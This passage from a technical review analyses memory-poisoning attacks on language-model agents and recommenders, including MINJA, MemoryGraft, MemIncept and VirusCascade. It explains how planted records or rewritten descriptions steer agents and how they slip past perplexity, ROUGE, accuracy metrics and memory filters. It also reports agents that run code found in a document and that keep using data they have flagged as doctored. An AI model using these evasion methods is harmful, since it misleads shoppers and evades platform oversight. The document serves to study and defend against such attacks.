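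The attack's weakness is that all three records must be retrieved together. If each had a 70% chance of retrieval, independent of the others, all three would reach the prompt only 34% of the time, so competition from genuine records should hurt this attack more than one that needs a single record. *MemIncept* nonetheless reports success rates comparable to those of openly malicious records and far better than those of single harmless-looking ones. A shop would need to know whether that would hold in a memory store full of competing requests for the same product.

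### Examples delivered in a document

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, by putting false successes in a document that it reads. The document looks like ordinary project documentation and contains code. The agent runs the code, which builds a store of 110 past "experiences". Of these, 100 describe sound practice and 10 recommend unsafe shortcuts labelled as validated and safe.

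Srivastava and He then asked the agent 12 routine questions. For each, it retrieved the three records that shared the most words with the question and the three closest to it in meaning, then dropped any duplicates. The planted, unsafe records made up 9% of the store but 48% of the records the agent retrieved (23 of 48).

That result is less striking than it first appears. Srivastava and He wrote the questions by hand, on subjects that the planted records also covered, such as data cleaning and anonymisation. The attacker's note also supplied the sound records, so the attacker chose which records the poisoned ones competed with. Srivastava and He say the agent went on to adopt the shortcuts, but they report figures only for retrieval.

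A more basic problem is that an agent that runs any code it finds in a document has already given up control, which is more serious than a corrupted memory. The experiment is better evidence of how a few well-placed records can dominate a search than of how an outsider would insert them. The closest case in retail might be a shop that loads a ready-made library of example tasks from a supplier.

### Does the attack need a shared memory?

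MINJA works against other customers only if they share a memory store with the attacker. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a shared store, and argue that such stores are common because an agent needs many records from varied users to perform well. They also cite a ChatGPT setting that lets users contribute their data to improve the model, but this is poor support because improving a model with users' data is different from putting one person's saved records into another person's prompt. They suggest that an attacker facing private stores could hijack the victim's account, but someone who controls a shopper's account has simpler ways to do harm.

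| Attack | Tested on | Route into the store | Needs a store shared between users? | What the success figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Shopping, hospital-records and quiz agents | Questions from an ordinary user | Yes, short of hijacking an account | Planted reasoning in the answer |
| InjecMEM | Conversational assistants | One message, or a tampered tool | Yes for the message, no for the tool | A fixed sentence in the answer |
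| MemoryGraft | Data-analysis agent | A document whose code the agent runs | No | Planted share of retrieved records |
| False precedents (Dash and colleagues) | General-purpose assistants | Outside content read during a task | No | Whether the agent saved the record, then whether it shaped a later answer |

MemIncept also poisons memory through queries, so it presumably needs users to share a memory store as much as MINJA does. InjecMEM's route into a private store is an email that a compromised tool passes to the agent. Tian and colleagues illustrate this route but don't measure how often it works.

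Dash and colleagues provide the best test of the objection, since their threat model rules out shared stores. One of their attacks, false precedent insertion, hides a made-up record of a past success in material the agent reads, formatted like the agent's own records. OpenClaw saved 32% of these records and Hermes saved 73%. Once saved, a record influenced a related answer in a later session 12% of the time on OpenClaw and 35% on Hermes, so the overall success rates were about 4% and 26%. Fake experience can therefore get into a private store, though far less reliably than MINJA's results suggest for a shared one.

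Tests on newer models point the same way for memory in general. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes MemGhost, an attack that silently gets outside content written into the memory of personal agents. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false preferences through documents, without a shared store. So the objection applies when the attacker can only ask the agent questions, but not when the attacker can plant text in content the agent reads. Attacks on a shared store can still reach more people, since one record can affect everyone who asks for a toothbrush, while an attacker using content has to reach each victim's agent.

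Neither Dong and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues tested a memory store that merges near-copies. Merging would remove most of MINJA's successive versions of one request, which are near-copies by design. The 15 different requests behind them would survive, however, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time without shortening. A store that also compared answers would have a better chance of catching the attack, because 15 different shopping requests that all end in the same floss product should stand out.

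Recommenders are more exposed to the problem of shared memory than personal assistants are. AgentCF's item memories are already shared, and a shop that added experience memory would have a commercial reason to pool that too, because a new customer's private store would be empty. The main reason not to pool it would be privacy, since pooled records put one customer's requests into another's prompts.

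Even so, a pooled experience memory inside a recommender remains hypothetical in this research. Dong and colleagues' WebShop result is the only one here that involves choosing products, and it comes from an agent that carries out a single shopping request and has no profile of the shopper. The result does not include an exposure rate for a target item across many users. If a conventional system first narrows the catalogue to a fixed list for the language model, a planted search step would have no effect, and the poisoned record could only influence the order of the list.

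## How hard the attacks are to notice

A rewritten description or a planted record benefits an attacker more the longer it stays in place, so the attacker needs to avoid being noticed. A shopper can read the item's public text. A moderator or a moderation filter can also check earlier versions of the text and the accounts buying the item. The platform's operator watches average recommendation quality, and an auditor could read what the agents have written to the memory store. Each published measure of stealth applies to only one of these observers.

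| Observer | What they look at | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | The item's description | How often readers suspected manipulation |
| Moderator or filter | The description, its earlier version, purchase patterns | Perplexity, ROUGE, and the target's exposure after filtering |
| Operator | Average ranking quality | H@K and NDCG for the items users really chose |
| Auditor | The memories of users and items | Nothing directly, though two memory filters come close |

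### Shoppers reading the description

Hao and colleagues had 20 volunteers each read 120 descriptions from the CDs and Vinyl data, in random order. Forty were originals, 40 came from DrunkAgent and 40 from VirusCascade. The volunteers flagged the texts they thought someone had manipulated and rated each text's factual consistency from 1 to 5.

| Text | Flagged as manipulated | Factual consistency |
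|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 4.31 |
| VirusCascade | 21.9% | 4.16 |
| DrunkAgent | 28.7% | 4.02 |

The readers suspected nearly one in five genuine descriptions, so their suspicion is almost useless as a warning. Suppose a shop has 10,000 descriptions and 100 of them come from VirusCascade. At these rates, readers would flag about 22 of the 100 and 1,911 of the other 9,900. Only one flagged description in 88 would be an attack, compared with one in 100 among all descriptions. If the 100 came from DrunkAgent, the figure would be one in 67.

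DrunkAgent's texts stood out more. Each percentage is based on 800 judgements, and if those were independent, the margin of error on the gap between two rows would be about four points. DrunkAgent's gap of 9.4 points is well outside that margin, and VirusCascade's gap of 2.6 is inside it. The true margin is probably wider, because the same 20 people made all the judgements. The significance test that Hao and colleagues report is for factual consistency, where VirusCascade did not differ significantly from the originals (p = 0.25), but a test with 20 readers could easily miss a small difference.

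These volunteers were looking for manipulation, so ordinary shoppers would probably notice less. Moderators might notice more, because a platform that bans testimonials in the description field could reject VirusCascade's review-like text however natural it sounds.

### How natural the text looks to a filter

Perplexity is the usual automatic check on whether a text reads like normal writing. A language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

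$$\text{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p_i}\Big)^{1/N}$$

$N$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th word. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Suppose a four-word phrase has word probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so the perplexity is 10. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Replacing the last word with a much stranger one, with a probability of 0.0001, raises the perplexity to 32. A short oddity has much less effect in a long text. In a 50-word description whose other words all have a probability of 0.1, the same strange word raises perplexity only from 10 to 11.5.

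| Dataset | Originals, mean | Originals, range | VirusCascade | DrunkAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and Vinyl | 28.78 | 10.31 to 90.02 | 32.22 | 49.93 |
| Movies and TV | 72.85 | 12.91 to 374.28 | 39.35 | 50.65 |

Both attacks have perplexities within the range of genuine descriptions on both datasets, and on Movies and TV both are below the genuine average. A filter that rejected everything above 49 would catch DrunkAgent on both datasets, but it would also reject a film description of average perplexity. The range is an easy standard to meet because it depends only on the two most extreme genuine descriptions. The share of genuine descriptions above 49.93 would be much more informative, but Hao and colleagues don't report it.

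VirusCascade scores well partly because the attacker uses perplexity to help choose among drafts. The scores also depend on the model that computes them. Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three different models writing the attack text, and the top of the range for the original CD descriptions was 90, 108 or 113. The choice of writing model doesn't affect the original descriptions, so the scoring model presumably changed.

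Yang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-Neo, an older open model, and found that DrunkAgent's text scored lower than that of six other text attacks. Several of those attacks misspell words, change punctuation or swap in near-synonyms, which tends to make a text look odd. DrunkAgent's text can easily read better than theirs and still read worse than an ordinary description, as it does on the CDs and Vinyl dataset.

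### Comparing the description with its earlier version

ROUGE measures how much of one text's wording reappears in another. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{runs of } n \text{ words that appear in both texts}}{\text{runs of } n \text{ words in the original}}$$

Suppose the original description of *Low Water* is "a quiet mystery set in an old port" and the new one is "an old port hides a quiet mystery". Six of the original's eight words survive, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75. The original has seven pairs of neighbouring words and four of them survive, so ROUGE-2 is 0.57. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, here "a quiet mystery", which gives 3/8, or 0.38. (Many programs also compute the share of the new text that comes from the original and combine the two.)

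VirusCascade replaces nearly all of the seller's phrasing. Its ROUGE-2 was 0.109 on CDs and Vinyl and 0.090 on Movies and TV. At 0.109, a 50-word original would keep about five of its 49 word pairs. Its ROUGE scores were still the highest of the three attacks compared. Hao and colleagues present this as evidence that it preserves the original's content, and they point out that the other two attacks had a ROUGE-2 of zero. Any ROUGE-2 above zero would therefore have been the highest.

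TextFooler, one of those rival attacks, is meant to replace only the most important words, so a ROUGE-2 of exactly zero is surprising. Either it replaced at least every other word or the originals were very short, in which case replacing a few words would change all of these scores a lot.

Shoppers never see the earlier version, so a low ROUGE score doesn't help them notice the attack. A platform that saves old versions could compare them at every edit and would find that a seller had rewritten almost the whole text, but sellers often do this for honest reasons. The comparison would be more useful if it also listed newly added claims, such as the appeals that VirusCascade borrows from bestsellers, and if the platform checked whether a few accounts with short histories bought the item soon afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and an attacker could avoid it by listing a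 new product with the crafted text from the start, since there would be no earlier version to compare.

### What the filters caught

Hao and colleagues ran VirusCascade against four existing defences on the CDs and Vinyl dataset. ONION deletes words that make a text much less predictable to a language model. Fraudar searches purchase records for unusually dense groups of accounts and items. TrustRAG removes suspicious retrieved passages, and A-MemGuard checks whether related memories lead the agent to consistent reasoning.

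| Filter | What it checks | Target's E@20, average of three systems | H@20 for genuine choices on AgentSEQ, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.461 | 0.270 |
| ONION | Item text | 0.220 | 0.410 |
| Fraudar | Purchase patterns | 0.320 | 0.380 |
| TrustRAG | Memory | 0.138 | 0.420 |
| A-MemGuard | Memory | 0.225 | 0.450 |

These tests don't show how well the filters detect the attacks. Hao and colleagues report how many users still saw the target, but not how many words, accounts or memories each filter removed, or how many of those were genuine. A filter that missed the attack completely but changed the ranking could appear to work.

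The last column suggests that something like this happened. Adding a filter raised AgentSEQ's accuracy by 11 to 18 points even when there was no attack, so the filtered systems must rank differently for reasons unrelated to the attack. Hao and colleagues caution that the filters change how the system produces its rankings, and that readers should compare attacks only under the same filter. The drop from 0.461 to 0.220 under ONION is therefore weak evidence that ONION detected the attack. Detection would also be surprising, because VirusCascade's text is fluent and ONION flags words that don't fit.

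Fraudar left the target with the most exposure, partly because it scores a group roughly by the number of links per member. If the five fake accounts share only the target, they and the target have five links among six members, or 0.83 per member. Ten genuine fans and the five albums they all own have 50 links among 15 members, or 3.3 per member, so they look far more suspicious. The fake accounts may also share some of the bestsellers they buy before the target, but Fraudar gives links to popular items less weight because fraudsters use them as camouflage.

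Yang and colleagues tested DrunkAgent against paraphrasing, in which OpenAI's o1 rewords the text. DrunkAgent still outperformed competing attacks, and on office products it did better with paraphrasing than without. Paraphrasing doesn't flag anything, so this test doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the attack. But the effect survives a change of wording, so a filter that searches for particular phrases could miss it.

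### Why average quality hides one promoted item

An operator who watches only recommendation accuracy would have little reason to suspect a VirusCascade attack. On AgentCF with CDs and Vinyl, H@20 for the items users chose fell from 0.260 to 0.250, a difference of one user in a hundred, and NDCG@20 rose from 0.082 to 0.083. Yang and colleagues likewise found no drastic change in HR@3 under DrunkAgent on any of their systems or datasets.

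This follows from how the measure works. When the target enters a user's top 20, the items below its new position each move down one place and one item drops out. H@20 changes for that user only if the dropped item is the one they really chose, which means it must have been in exactly 20th place. If the 26% of users with a hit were spread evenly over the 20 places, 1.3% of users would have their real choice in 20th. VirusCascade showed the target to 37.4% of users, so the expected loss is about

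$$0.374 \times \frac{0.260}{20} \approx 0.005$$

Promoting one item to more than a third of all users would lower H@20 only from 0.260 to about 0.255. The actual loss from displacing other items should be even smaller, since some users may have seen the target anyway and a working recommender puts more of its hits near the top of the list.

The attacks still leave a faint trace in the results. H@20 fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset in Hao and colleagues' tables, by an average of 1.6 points over all 12. That is more than displacement should cause. The fake accounts' own purchases may account for some of the loss, because each purchase rewrites item memories that genuine users' agents later read. RandAttack, whose fake accounts buy random items, lowered H@20 by 3.8 points on the six main combinations, compared with 1.7 for VirusCascade. Using more fake accounts also increases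 the loss. When their number rose from 5% to 12% of the number of genuine users on AgentCF, E@20 rose by only 0.059 and H@20 fell from 0.250 to 0.205. A platform with millions of users could measure a drop of that size, but it would still have to work out the cause.

Counting how many users see each item would expose the promotion directly. It would be harder to tell whether an obscure product had become popular because of an attack or for ordinary reasons, and neither study tried to do so.

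### Good scores for unsuitable recommendations

An average can also hide recommendations that are wrong for the person receiving them. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed ten users' 23-turn investment conversations through agents built on seven language models. They ran every conversation twice, once with accurate market data and once with data altered to make risky stocks look safe and safe ones look risky.

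NDCG hardly changed under the attack. The average ratio of the score in the attacked runs to the score in the clean runs ranged from 0.99 to 1.25, depending on the model. In the attacked runs, 65% to 93% of turns included at least one stock too risky for the investor, but that range overstates the attack's effect because 46% to 78% of turns in the clean runs did too. The agents chose three to five stocks from only ten, and one bad pick was enough for a turn to count. The attack did make the picks worse on every model. On a five-point risk scale, the riskiest pick exceeded the investor's limit by an average of 0.13 to 0.48 points more than in the clean runs.

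NDCG did not detect this because the dataset gives each stock the same relevance grade for every user. Replacing Verizon with Amazon in a cautious investor's list barely changes the score, even though Amazon is much riskier. Wu and colleagues built a version, sNDCG, that gives no credit for any stock above the user's risk limit. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack lowered NDCG from 0.744 to 0.723 and sNDCG from 0.467 to 0.290. In a small retail pilot, NDCG stayed at 97% of its clean level even though every turn contained an unsuitable product. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that choose software tools for an agent, where two rankings can have similar NDCG but very different risk near the top.

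AgentDrift's attack corrupts the data that tools return, not memory, so the paper is evidence about ranking metrics in general. Its remedy, sNDCG, would do little against VirusCascade because it needs a label that makes an item unsuitable for a user, such as a risk score or an age rating, and an obscure harbour mystery has no such label. Showing the book to Ines isn't unsafe, and she might enjoy it, but it harms the seller whose book it displaced.

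The agents did not explicitly question the reliability of the data in any of 1,563 doctored turns. In *Sell Me This Stock*, a revised version of the study with eight models, a cross-check against one frontier model's own knowledge flagged the doctored data in 99% to 100% of turns. The recommendations were still no more suitable overall, since detection does not help if the agent keeps using the data it has flagged.

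### Reading the memory itself

No recommender study described here has tested how accurately a reader can tell corrupted memories from clean ones. Hao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues searched memories only for phrases or ideas they had planted themselves, which an auditor would not know to look for.

The tests of TrustRAG and A-MemGuard come closest to testing an auditor, because both filters screen memory content automatically. TrustRAG's remaining exposure of 0.138 is the lowest of the four filters and is below the 0.20 that random order would give, so screening memory may be promising. But the doubts about the filter tests apply here too, and Hao and colleagues don't report which memories either filter rejected. Checking memories against one another is also weaker against an attack that spreads, because the more memories a planted claim reaches, the more of them agree with it.

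Some attacks would be harder for an auditor to notice than others. VirusCascade is designed to leave memories that describe ordinary tastes in plain prose. The agent also guesses at honest customers' tastes during reflection, as it did with Ines, so an auditor who flagged every unsupported preference would flag a large part of the memory store. MemIncept's records are even harder to fault, since each one is harmless when read alone. DrunkAgent should be easier to catch, because an item with many buyers and a memory that never changes would be suspicious. To check for this, the platform would need to save old copies of item memories, which AgentCF does not do.

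An auditor could also measure what a memory does instead of judging how it reads. *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector for agents in general, compares paired runs of an agent to estimate how a drifting memory changes its behaviour. It counts action drift when the next step uses a different tool, different inputs or a different order of calls, and outcome drift when the change leads to a security violation or affects the task. In a shop, an auditor could delete the sentence about harbours from Ines's profile, rank the candidates again and see whether *Low Water* drops. If it does, the sentence affects the ranking, but so would any real preference. DriftGuard's outcome measure covers violations such as using a forbidden tool or secretly sending data to an attacker, and recommending the wrong mystery novel breaks no such rule.
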